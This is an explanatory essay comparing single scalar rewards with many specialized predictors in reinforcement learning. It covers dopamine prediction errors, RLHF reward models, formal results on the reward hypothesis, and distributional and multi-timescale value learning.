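# Many Specialized Predictors or One Scalar Reward in Brains and AI Agents

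## Rewards, predictions, and what it means to have many of them

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring reward. The term refers to both a branch of machine learning and a family of theories about how animals learn, and researchers in the two fields have exchanged ideas since the early 1980s. In the standard version, the learner receives one number at each moment, called a scalar reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total over time. For nearly thirty years, neuroscientists have had good evidence that dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast a signal that such a learner would need. Companies that build chatbots rely on a similar number, a score for each answer.

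Neuroscientists have since found that dopamine neurons differ in what they respond to, and some engineers now give their AI systems several rewards, or several predictions of one reward. People disagree about whether the extra numbers do anything that a single well-chosen number could not. They often misunderstand each other because "many" can mean at least four things.

### Reward, value and policy

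A reward is a number that arrives at a particular moment. A drop of juice might count as 1, no juice as 0 and a shock as −1. But rewards often come late. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later. By then it has made several turns, and any of them could have been the mistake.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, use this rat to explain two other things a learner needs. One is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, or "state", such as going left at this junction. The other is a value function, which predicts, for each state, the total reward still to come if the rat keeps to its policy. A rat with a good value function can recognize a bad turn before it reaches the dead end, because the turn takes it from a state with a high value to one with a low value.

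Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The value of a state s is

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the learner looks. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the value. With γ = 0.99 it adds 0.90, and with γ = 0.5 it adds about 0.001.

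The simplest rule for learning these predictions comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) gives the example of someone who expects £10 and receives £16, so the prediction error is £6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next prediction rises by half the error, to £13. Once the prediction is right, the error is zero and learning stops.

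That rule treats each trial as a single event and has no place for time within it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto supplied one in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning. Their starting point is that a correct value function has to agree with itself from one moment to the next: the value of a state must equal the reward received on leaving it plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Any gap between the two is an error, and the learner can compute it at once:

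δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new state, and r is the reward received in moving from s to s′. The learner then multiplies the error by the learning rate α and adds the result to its old prediction.

Suppose a mouse in a corridor predicts 0.5 units of future water. It steps forward to a junction, getting no water on the way, and now predicts 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the value of the corridor rises from 0.5 to 0.522. The mouse learns from this step even without water because its prediction rose when it moved. Over many runs, such updates spread value back from the water towards the start of the corridor.

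### Why neuroscientists read dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine neurons release the chemical dopamine onto other cells. Humans have about 400,000 of them, according to Diederen and Fletcher, and most sit in two small clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres spread widely through the brain, and many end in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. Fibres from the cortex connect to striatal cells at the same points, so dopamine could change what those cells learn from the cortex.

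Schultz and colleagues brought together recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light, and the juice produced no response. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and no cue in between marked the time.

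The formula for δ gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice counts as 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, every prediction is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the prediction just before the juice is 1, so the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. When the light comes on unannounced, the prediction jumps from 0 to 1, so the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

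Between 55 and 80% of the neurons behaved this way. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, gives 75 to 80% for the response to unpredicted food or drink, which begins within a tenth of a second and can triple the firing rate. Firing has less room to fall, since the cells fire only three to five times a second at rest, which raised doubts about whether dopamine could signal disappointment as precisely as pleasant surprise. Schultz argues that researchers should measure how long the pause in firing lasts, and that by this measure the negative errors are graded too.

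Even if dopamine firing closely matches a formula, it may not teach the animal anything. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and then gets the light and a sound together before the food, it learns nothing about the sound, because no error remains to learn from. This is called blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in a blocking experiment, which was enough to restore the learning. This is much better evidence that the firing teaches the animal than recordings alone, and other laboratories have since found the basic pattern in other species and with other methods.

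Not all the evidence supports the theory. Dudhabhate and Costa place the clearest error signals in one pathway, from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens in the lower part of the striatum. They also describe experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward, which a pure reward error cannot explain. They think neuroscientists will either improve the theory substantially or give it up.

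### How a language model gets a reward

An animal in an experiment can be rewarded with juice, but a language model's trainers must construct a reward. They need one because a model trained only to predict the next piece of text may continue well past the answer to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this training. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the name and then continued with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

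Lambert describes three steps in the classic form of that further training. Trainers first show the model examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect judgments from people who compare answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which usually starts out as a copy of the first. The reward model learns to give any answer a single score. The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 normally links these scores to the judgments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the judge should pick A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the actual choices. Adding 10 to every score would change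 nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

In the last step, the language model acts as the policy. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The trainers also subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its starting version, because the reward model was trained on answers of a certain kind and may score others inaccurately.

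Training here also compares reward with an expectation, as in the dopamine account. One common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, learns a value function and measures how much better an answer did than predicted. Another, group relative policy optimization, uses no value function and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. Lambert stresses that the score is only a proxy for what people want. He also notes that human preferences are now one of several sources of reward, and that much recent effort goes into tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

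### A mouse with two ports

Schultz and colleagues point out a limitation of their 1997 account of dopamine. The neurons responded in much the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, and air puffs or salty water did not set off the same bursts. A learner with only this signal knows that things went better than predicted, but not in what respect. It might, they write, "learn to approach food when it is actually thirsty". They thought other parts of the brain probably keep track of the kind of reward.

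For example, a mouse can put its nose into a port on the left or right. It has learned three predictions for each port, with expected harm expressed as a negative number.

| | Water | Food | Threat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left port | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Right port | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

If the mouse gives the three predictions equal weight, the right port scores 0.7 and the left port 0.3, so it goes right. If the mouse becomes thirsty and water counts double, the left port scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and the right port 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so it goes left, without having visited either port in the meantime. A mouse that had stored only the totals, 0.3 and 0.7, would have had to learn the new totals from experience.

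In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a model of this type for the brain. Each kind of reward has its own value function Vᵢ and its own error δᵢ, and the animal's total value is the sum of mᵢVᵢ, where the weight mᵢ reflects its current need for reward i. They also show that if the weights never change, this sum equals the value that an ordinary learner with one reward would arrive at. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the animal can add up the weighted rewards before it learns or the weighted values afterwards and get the same result. This requires every value function to assume the same policy and discount factor. For a mouse whose needs stayed fixed, the last column would therefore be enough.

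### Four meanings of "many"

The mouse with two ports has many signals but is otherwise simple. Each of its predictions is an average, all of them use the same discount factor, and it has one copy of each.

A different mouse cares only about water. Its left port gives 1.6 units on half of its visits and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.8. If the mouse stores only averages, it cannot tell this port from one that gives 0.8 units every time. It could if it also had predictors for the low and high ends of what it might receive. It would then have many statistics of one reward. Methods of this kind are called distributional reinforcement learning.

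A mouse could instead predict only average water, but over several time horizons, each with its own discount factor. Suppose a predictor with γ = 0.9 gives 0.35. That might mean a full unit of water ten steps away, or 0.35 units right now. A second predictor with γ = 0.5 distinguishes the two cases, since it gives 0.001 in the first and 0.35 in the second. There is a hint of something similar in the brain. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* stimulated cells in three parts of the striatum, measured the dopamine release that followed and estimated a discount factor for each part. The estimates were closer to 1 in the two upper regions than in the nucleus accumbens, but the difference was not statistically significant.

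The last possibility is many estimates of the same quantity. Five networks all learn the average amount of water at the left port, with the same discount factor but from different samples of visits. If their estimates are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, the disagreement is a sign that the mouse has not seen enough. Engineers build ensembles of reward models on this principle. Unlike the spread of a risky reward, with which it is easily confused, this disagreement shrinks with experience. After a thousand visits, the five estimates will be close to 0.8, but the port will still give 1.6 half of the time, so the spread of rewards will be as wide as before.

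A designer who adds a predictor makes four independent choices: which signal it predicts, which statistic of that signal, over what horizon, and from which sample of experience. Combining three signals, five statistics, two horizons and four samples would give 120 predictors. The system would still work if any of those numbers were one.

Many predictors are therefore compatible with a scalar reward. A system can have many statistics, horizons and estimates while it pursues a single reward, and only having many signals involves more than one. Even then, Millidge and colleagues' result implies that the extra signals change the choice only if the weights can change or if the system combines the signals in some way other than a fixed weighted sum. In recordings, two dopamine neurons that respond differently to the same drop of juice might differ in signal, statistic or horizon, or might have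 learned from different experience. Dudhabhate and Costa report that several groups now explain departures from the classic theory by supposing that different dopamine neurons serve different value functions in parallel. Such variety would count against a single scalar reward only if the neurons differed in the signal they predict.

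## The case for a single scalar reward

Richard Sutton, co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of one scalar signal, the reward, that the learner receives. On this view, a mouse that needs food and water and has to avoid hawks has a single goal, because food, water and danger all raise or lower the same total.

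Reward in this sense is different from pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha reports on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, and gives the example of an athlete who trains through pain for the reward of reaching a goal. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

### One reward, many abilities

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which makes a bolder claim, about abilities rather than goals. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximization of reward. Its example is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To get that reward, the squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill.

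"Reward Is Enough" argues that maximizing a single reward explains more than a list of separate goals would, because it accounts for why an animal has an ability and how its abilities come to work together. Researchers on the board game Go used to study openings, tactics and endgames separately, and had great trouble combining them. The program AlphaZero received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. It learned all of these skills together and found new openings.

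Silver and colleagues claim that a simple reward in a rich enough world will produce abilities that nobody chose to reward. They distinguish this from the weaker claim that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They expect many different rewards to work, since a squirrel would need to see and climb whether it maximized food or survival time. But they give no guarantee about how long the learning would take, and their examples (board games, Atari games and robotic grasping) are much simpler than a squirrel's forest. The argument also doesn't show that several rewards would do worse, because a squirrel with separate rewards for food and safety would need the same abilities. Vamplew and colleagues responded by defending vector rewards.

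### What a goal must be like to fit one reward

In an interview with AIhub, Sutton used the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right, and every goal is a matter of maximizing reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) draw this conclusion in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, then ask exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

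They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Because the world is uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give different histories with different probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out four conditions for preferences of this kind:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
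- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a person ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, there is some chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise, that they like exactly as much as a certain banana.

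Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose someone is indifferent between a banana and a lottery with a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of a chocolate. If the chocolate has a utility of 0 and the apple 1, the banana must have a utility of 0.6.

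This gives one number for a whole history, whereas a reward arrives at every step. Bowling and colleagues bridge the gap by making each reward the change in utility that the latest step brings:

r = u(history with the new step) − u(history before it)

The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. So any goal that meets the four conditions can be expressed as a scalar reward, as long as the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

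Most reinforcement learning uses a simpler reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about time. Take two histories A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the factor must be the same for every A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

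If a mouse values juice 10 units above food and the factor for walking down a corridor is 0.9, then the corridor followed by juice must be worth 9 units more than the corridor followed by food. Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, with a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of the step alone. This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

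This gives defenders of the hypothesis a precise position, and critics can say which condition a reasonable goal breaks. Completeness is an obvious candidate, since someone may have no preference between a just outcome and a merciful one and yet not like them equally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that the hypothesis leaves out goals whose parts have no common measure or cannot be compared at all. People also break the conditions in experiments, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave while pursuing a goal is separate from what the goal is.

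### One scale for dopamine

A mouse can enter only one port at a time, so it needs some way to compare water with food. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues that dopamine neurons already respond to rewards on a suitable scale, their value to the animal. In one test, monkeys chose a guaranteed amount of juice as often as a gamble with a smaller average amount, because they liked the risk enough to make up for the difference. Their dopamine neurons responded similarly to both options. In another test, the reward was always 0.15 millilitres larger than the gamble's average, and the neurons responded more strongly in the range of amounts where an extra drop mattered most to the monkey.

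Schultz reports that monkeys' choices met three of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions: completeness, transitivity and continuity. He does not list independence.

Schultz then explains how such a signal could lead an animal to the best reward available. Say a monkey expects four drops of juice and finds a place that gives six. That sets off a dopamine burst, but once the monkey expects six drops, it has to find something better to get another. If the supply falls to three drops, the prediction falls too, and four drops will again set off a burst. An animal drawn to the bursts will keep seeking better rewards until none are available. Monkeys and rodents repeat actions that lead experimenters to stimulate their dopamine neurons, which is strong evidence that animals are drawn to the bursts. Schultz thinks the same mechanism may make people restless and greedy.

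Schultz accepts that dopamine neurons also respond briefly to any striking stimulus before the prediction error appears, and that their slower activity varies with movement, risk and arousal. In his view, this doesn't undermine the mechanism, because most of the neurons still send the fast error signal. But the stimulation experiments cannot show that the neurons all send the same signal, because they activate many neurons together and, as Schultz notes, blur the differences between them. The most detailed tests of value also used juice, so the case for a common scale is stronger for amounts of juice than for everything an animal needs. In his account, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the striatum and the amygdala also track the values of options and may steer choices directly.

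### Two rooms and two colours

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample to the formal case. In a world with two states and two actions, the learner should take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

For instance, a robot might move back and forth between a left room and a right room and drop a red or a blue token on each visit. Its designer wants one room to get only red tokens and the other only blue, and either arrangement will do. Here are two attempts at a reward, with the robot's total for one visit to each room:

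| Reward | Red left, blue right | Blue left, red right | Red in both | Blue in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for red on the left, 1 for blue on the right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 for every token | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first reward makes one acceptable arrangement the best and the other the worst. The second makes all four arrangements equally good, including the two unacceptable ones.

No other choice of numbers will work. The two acceptable arrangements together use each of the four possible rewards once (red left, blue left, red right and blue right), and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have equal totals. If both acceptable arrangements score 10, the unacceptable ones must add up to 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. Discounting doesn't change this, because it scales the right-room rewards by the same factor in every arrangement. Abel and colleagues report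 that no choice of rewards works for any discount factor or any way of moving between the two states.

They also tested how common such failures are. In small simulated worlds, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours for each setting and checked whether a Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and failures were more common when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. Because the worlds were tiny and the sets random, the exact rates are weak evidence about the tasks that people care about. The checking method may be more useful, since it quickly finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

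Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition, under which adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but not reverse it. Here, after a red token in one room, a blue token is better than a red one in the other, and vice versa.

A designer who is content with one arrangement can use the first reward in the table. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single behaviour optimal if that behaviour is a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. They think this is not enough, because learners in complicated worlds rarely find the best behaviour. Under the first reward, a robot that has not yet learned the best arrangement would earn more reward for red in both rooms than for the other acceptable arrangement. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a reward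 can rank all behaviours correctly, including the imperfect ones.

### Trade-offs, risks and open options

By that standard, Skalse and Abate find that Markov rewards fail for most goals of three kinds.

Some goals combine several rewards. A weighted sum of them with fixed weights is itself a scalar reward, as with the mouse whose needs never change. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no other way of combining rewards can be expressed as a scalar reward. This rules out putting safety strictly ahead of speed, maximizing the lowest of several scores, and maximizing one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

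Other goals involve risk. A cautious person might prefer a certain 5 units to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this by letting each extra unit count for less, for example by taking the square root of the total. Someone with nothing then gets √5 = 2.24 from the safe option and an average of 1.66 from the gamble, so they should take the safe option. Someone who already has 100 units gets 10.25 from the safe option and an average of 10.27 from the gamble, so they should gamble. The right choice depends on what they already have, which a Markov reward does not track. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard formulas for risk aversion have no Markov reward when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical uses.

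Other goals concern what the learner could do, and Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. For example, a robot might be told to always remain able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. A designer who knows the building can penalize dropping off each ledge that the robot couldn't climb back up, but those penalties would be wrong in a different building. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can match such a goal in any one known environment, but that no single reward matches it in all environments unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

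### What a reward with a memory costs

Defenders of the scalar reward can reply that many of these failures come from the Markov restriction, which is not part of Sutton's hypothesis. Silver and colleagues list risk-averse goals among those that one reward can represent. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but in Silver and colleagues' framework the environment produces the reward, which may depend on the whole past.

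Sometimes the reward requires little memory. The robot needs to remember only the colour of its last token to receive a reward of 1 whenever the colour changes. The cautious learner needs a running total, and its reward is the increase in the square root of that total. Gaining five units then gives a reward of 2.24 to a learner with nothing and 0.25 to one with 100.

In general, though, the reward may have to depend on the full history. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are ten billion possible histories of ten steps, and a learner would hardly ever see the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that such rewards are a realistic target for learning. The learner also has to include the memory in its own representation of its situation, or the same action in the same place would seem to be rewarded differently for no reason. And the reward no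 longer measures how good things are now, as it usually does in biology and economics.

Giving a reward memory also doesn't let it express goals that break any of the original four conditions. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals with a limit on a second reward. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 2 with a score of −1, so the company prefers A. Then suppose a coin flip decides between the chosen plan and a very safe plan that earns nothing and scores +1. With A, the company now earns 0.5 on average with a safety score of 0.5. With B, it earns 1 with a score of 0, which is within the limit, so it prefers B. Mixing the same third plan into both options has reversed the company's preference, which breaks independence, one of the four conditions.

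One might conclude that the company's goal is incoherent, or that independence is too strict for limits on averages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does not settle the question, saying that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. A reward based only on history cannot express the goal of always being able to return for a different reason. That goal concerns what could have happened, so the reward would need a model of the environment as well as a memory.

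A designer can also use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some vector of Markov rewards can specify any set of acceptable behaviours, provided each behaviour is a fixed rule. For the robot, one reward could count red tokens and another blue tokens, and an arrangement would be acceptable if both totals were above zero. The robot would need no memory, but it would no longer be maximizing a single number.

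### Many predictions for one reward

These arguments allow a learner to predict any number of things. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent might maximize its reward indirectly, by learning to predict value, building a model of its world and planning with it. Sutton has defended both a single scalar reward and learning many predictions, and he helped to develop general value functions, which predict any signal a designer chooses, over any horizon. A mouse whose only reward is water would still benefit from predicting hawks, because it must survive to drink. It might have thousands of such predictors, some for signals that are not rewards, and still judge every course of action by the water it expects to get.

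## The case for predicting one reward in many ways

Even a mouse that seeks only water can learn more about the water than how much to expect on average. Two families of algorithms learn this extra information. Distributional reinforcement learning uses many predictors that range from pessimistic to optimistic, and multi-timescale learning uses many predictors that cover different spans of future time. Their advocates argue that a single average discards information that would help a learner learn faster or adapt when its circumstances change.

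### Two learning rates for each predictor

The ordinary learning rule multiplies every prediction error by the same learning rate. Distributional learning gives each predictor i two learning rates, one for positive errors and one for negative errors:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁺δᵢ when δᵢ is positive

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αᵢ⁻δᵢ when δᵢ is negative

Suppose a port gives 10 units of water on half of all visits and nothing on the rest. A predictor with α⁺ = 0.02 and α⁻ = 0.08 starts with a prediction of 5. A visit with water raises the prediction by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and a visit without water lowers it by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, so it drifts down. The drift stops at 2, where a visit with water adds 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 and a visit without water subtracts 0.08 × 2 = 0.16.

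For this port, the balance point is where α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, which gives V = 10 × α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). Statisticians write τ for the fraction α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) and call the balance point the τ-expectile of the rewards. τ depends only on the ratio of the two learning rates. When the rates are equal, τ is 0.5 and the expectile is the ordinary mean.

| α⁺ | α⁻ | τ | Settles at | Error if the port gives 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
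| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 2 | +2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8 | −4 |

The last column shows that the same four units of water produce a positive error in the pessimistic predictor and a negative error in the optimistic one. In the ordinary theory every predictor settles at 5, so every error has the same sign. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons differ in this way, and looked for the differences in mice.

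At a port that always gives 5 units, all three predictions would settle at 5, so the mouse can tell from their spread which kind of port it is visiting.

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) proves that a predictor of this kind converges to its expectile for any bounded reward, provided that the draws are independent and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. With constant learning rates, as in the table, it keeps moving around the expectile. The paper is about economics, where Faruk Gul proposed a theory in 1991 of people who feel a disappointment more strongly than a pleasant surprise of the same size. His formula for what a gamble is worth to them is an expectile. Someone who weights disappointments four times as heavily would value the port at 2, as the pessimistic predictor does.

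### Expectiles and quantiles

Some distributional algorithms learn quantiles instead. The 0.75-quantile is the number that three quarters of the rewards fall below, and the 0.5-quantile is the median. To learn a quantile, the algorithm uses only the sign of the error. For example, it might add 0.03 to its prediction whenever the reward is higher than predicted and subtract 0.01 whenever it is lower. These steps cancel out when rewards fall below the prediction three times as often as above it, which happens at the 0.75-quantile.

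Expectiles depend on how large the rewards are, while quantiles depend only on their order. If a port gives 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 units with equal chance, the median (a quantile) and the mean (an expectile) are both 4. If the 8 becomes 58, the median is still 4 but the mean is 14. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, describe both methods as minimizing an error that counts more on one side of the prediction than the other. Quantile learning minimizes the absolute error and expectile learning the squared error.

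Quantiles are easier to interpret than expectiles, since each one is the value below which a given share of rewards falls. Dabney and colleagues still used expectiles in their model of the brain, because a neuron that followed the quantile rule would have to respond equally to a small surprise and a large one, which they thought physiologically implausible. They add that the choice made little difference to the pattern of their results.

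Expectiles have a drawback when the reward is several steps away. A predictor in the corridor outside the port learns from the predictions at the port, and treating those predictions as possible amounts of water leads to errors. The port's predictors predict 2, 5 and 8. If the corridor's predictors learn from these three numbers as equally likely outcomes, with no discounting, they settle at 3.5, 5 and 6.5. One step further back the values are 4.25, 5 and 5.75, and five steps from the port all three are within 0.1 of 5. The mouse would conclude that it was certain to get about 5 units, although it would still get 10 or nothing.

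*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identified this collapse and argued that designers must distinguish summaries of a distribution from samples of it. An algorithm can avoid the collapse by first finding rewards that would produce expectiles of 2, 5 and 8, such as 0 and 10 with equal probability, and then learning from those rewards. Quantiles cause less trouble because, when evenly spaced, they already resemble a sample. For example, the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles of this port are 0 and 10.

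### What the Atari results showed

Distributional learning attracted attention because it outscored DQN on Atari video games. DQN learned from the screen and the score to estimate the average value of each joystick action. The original distributional version, C51, replaced each average with a histogram of possible totals. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) used quantiles instead and scored higher than C51 and many other improved versions of DQN. According to Lowet and colleagues, distributional methods improved on DQN by up to two and a half times. Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that distributional learning helped more than either prioritized replay or double DQN, which researchers had regarded as major advances. These results are several years old and don't show how much the method would add to a current agent.

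These agents chose the action with the highest average, just as DQN does. The rest of the distribution had no direct effect on their choices, so it must have helped them learn.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives the usual explanation, that predicting a distribution makes a network represent its situation in more detail. Dabney and colleagues tested this with a task that required no actions. A network saw a picture of a dog or a bird and had to predict the reward. Birds always led to a reward of 1, while dogs led to −1 or 3 with equal chance, which also averages 1. A network that predicts only averages can predict correctly without telling dogs from birds, and it learned no features that distinguished them. The distributional network did learn such features.

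After 1,000 trials, the dogs began to give 3 every time. The distributional network learned the new prediction much faster because it could already recognize a dog. In a control experiment, the pictures changed to aeroplanes and ships at the same point, so the old features were of little use, and most of the advantage disappeared. Dabney and colleagues also rule out network size as the explanation, because the distributional network had more outputs but the layers beneath them were the same size.

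The control makes the explanation convincing for dogs and birds. It is less clear how much of the Atari gain it explains, and Dabney and colleagues claim only that better representations are part of the reason. If they are right, the benefit doesn't depend on using the distribution to make choices, and other additional predictions might work equally well. They note that other researchers had made a similar proposal about learning with several discount factors. The distribution itself would matter to an animal whose attitude to risk can change, such as a starving rat that should gamble on getting the large meal it needs.

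### Why one horizon confuses size and delay

A single discounted value combines the size of a reward with its delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 after two steps and a reward of 1.11 after three steps are both worth 0.81. Further training would not separate them, because 0.81 is the correct value for both.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | Second value ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 after two steps | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
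| Reward of 1.11 after three steps | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A second predictor with γ = 0.5 distinguishes them. Doubling the reward doubles both values, so the ratio in the last column depends only on the delay. A learner can therefore work out the delay from the ratio, and then the reward's size from either value.

The same idea extends to a series of rewards. If r̄₀, r̄₁, r̄₂ and so on are the average rewards at each step, the usual discounted sum can be read as a function of γ:

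V(γ) = r̄₀ + r̄₁γ + r̄₂γ² + …

Predictions made with different discount factors can together show when rewards will arrive, even though each one summarizes the whole future in a single number. Each discount factor gives one equation with the same unknowns, the rewards at each step. Suppose rewards can come only now, one step from now or two steps from now, and that predictors with γ = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 hold the values 2.52, 1.00 and 0.12. The only solution is no reward now, 1 at the next step and 2 at the step after.

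Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, point out that a set of value functions with different discount factors is the z-transform of the expected rewards, a well-known mathematical tool. The Laplace transform multiplies a signal that varies over time by a decaying exponential and adds up the result, for every rate of decay. The z-transform does the same for a signal that comes in steps. It can be inverted, so a learner with enough discount factors could recover the expected reward at every future step. For the inversion, Masset and colleagues drew on a code that Tano, Dayan and Pouget (2020) developed in *A local temporal difference code for distributional reinforcement learning*.

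Masset and colleagues acknowledge that the direct inversion works poorly when the learned values are noisy. At γ = 0.5, for example, a reward twenty steps away adds about one millionth of its size to the value, so a tiny prediction error hides it. The inversion also recovers only average rewards. An even chance of 10 units in two steps produces the same values as a certain 5 units in two steps, so a learner that accounts for both timing and risk would need several horizons and several expectiles.

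### How exponential predictors add up to a hyperbola

Discounting in people and animals seems closer to hyperbolic than to a fixed fraction per step. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value falls as 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets how steeply it falls. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves the value, but the step from ten to eleven removes only a twelfth of what is left.

This can reverse a preference. With k = 1, a reward of 1 after one step is worth 0.5 and a reward of 1.4 after two steps is worth 0.47, so the learner prefers the smaller, earlier reward. If both are delayed by ten more steps, they are worth 0.083 and 0.108, so it prefers the larger one. A learner with a single discount factor never reverses its preference, because the delay multiplies both values by the same number.

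But a group of such learners can produce the hyperbola. If their discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ across the group is 1/(1 + t). *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) uses this principle in a model with many "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor and its own estimate of the situation. Although each micro-agent discounts exponentially, the agent as a whole discounts hyperbolically.

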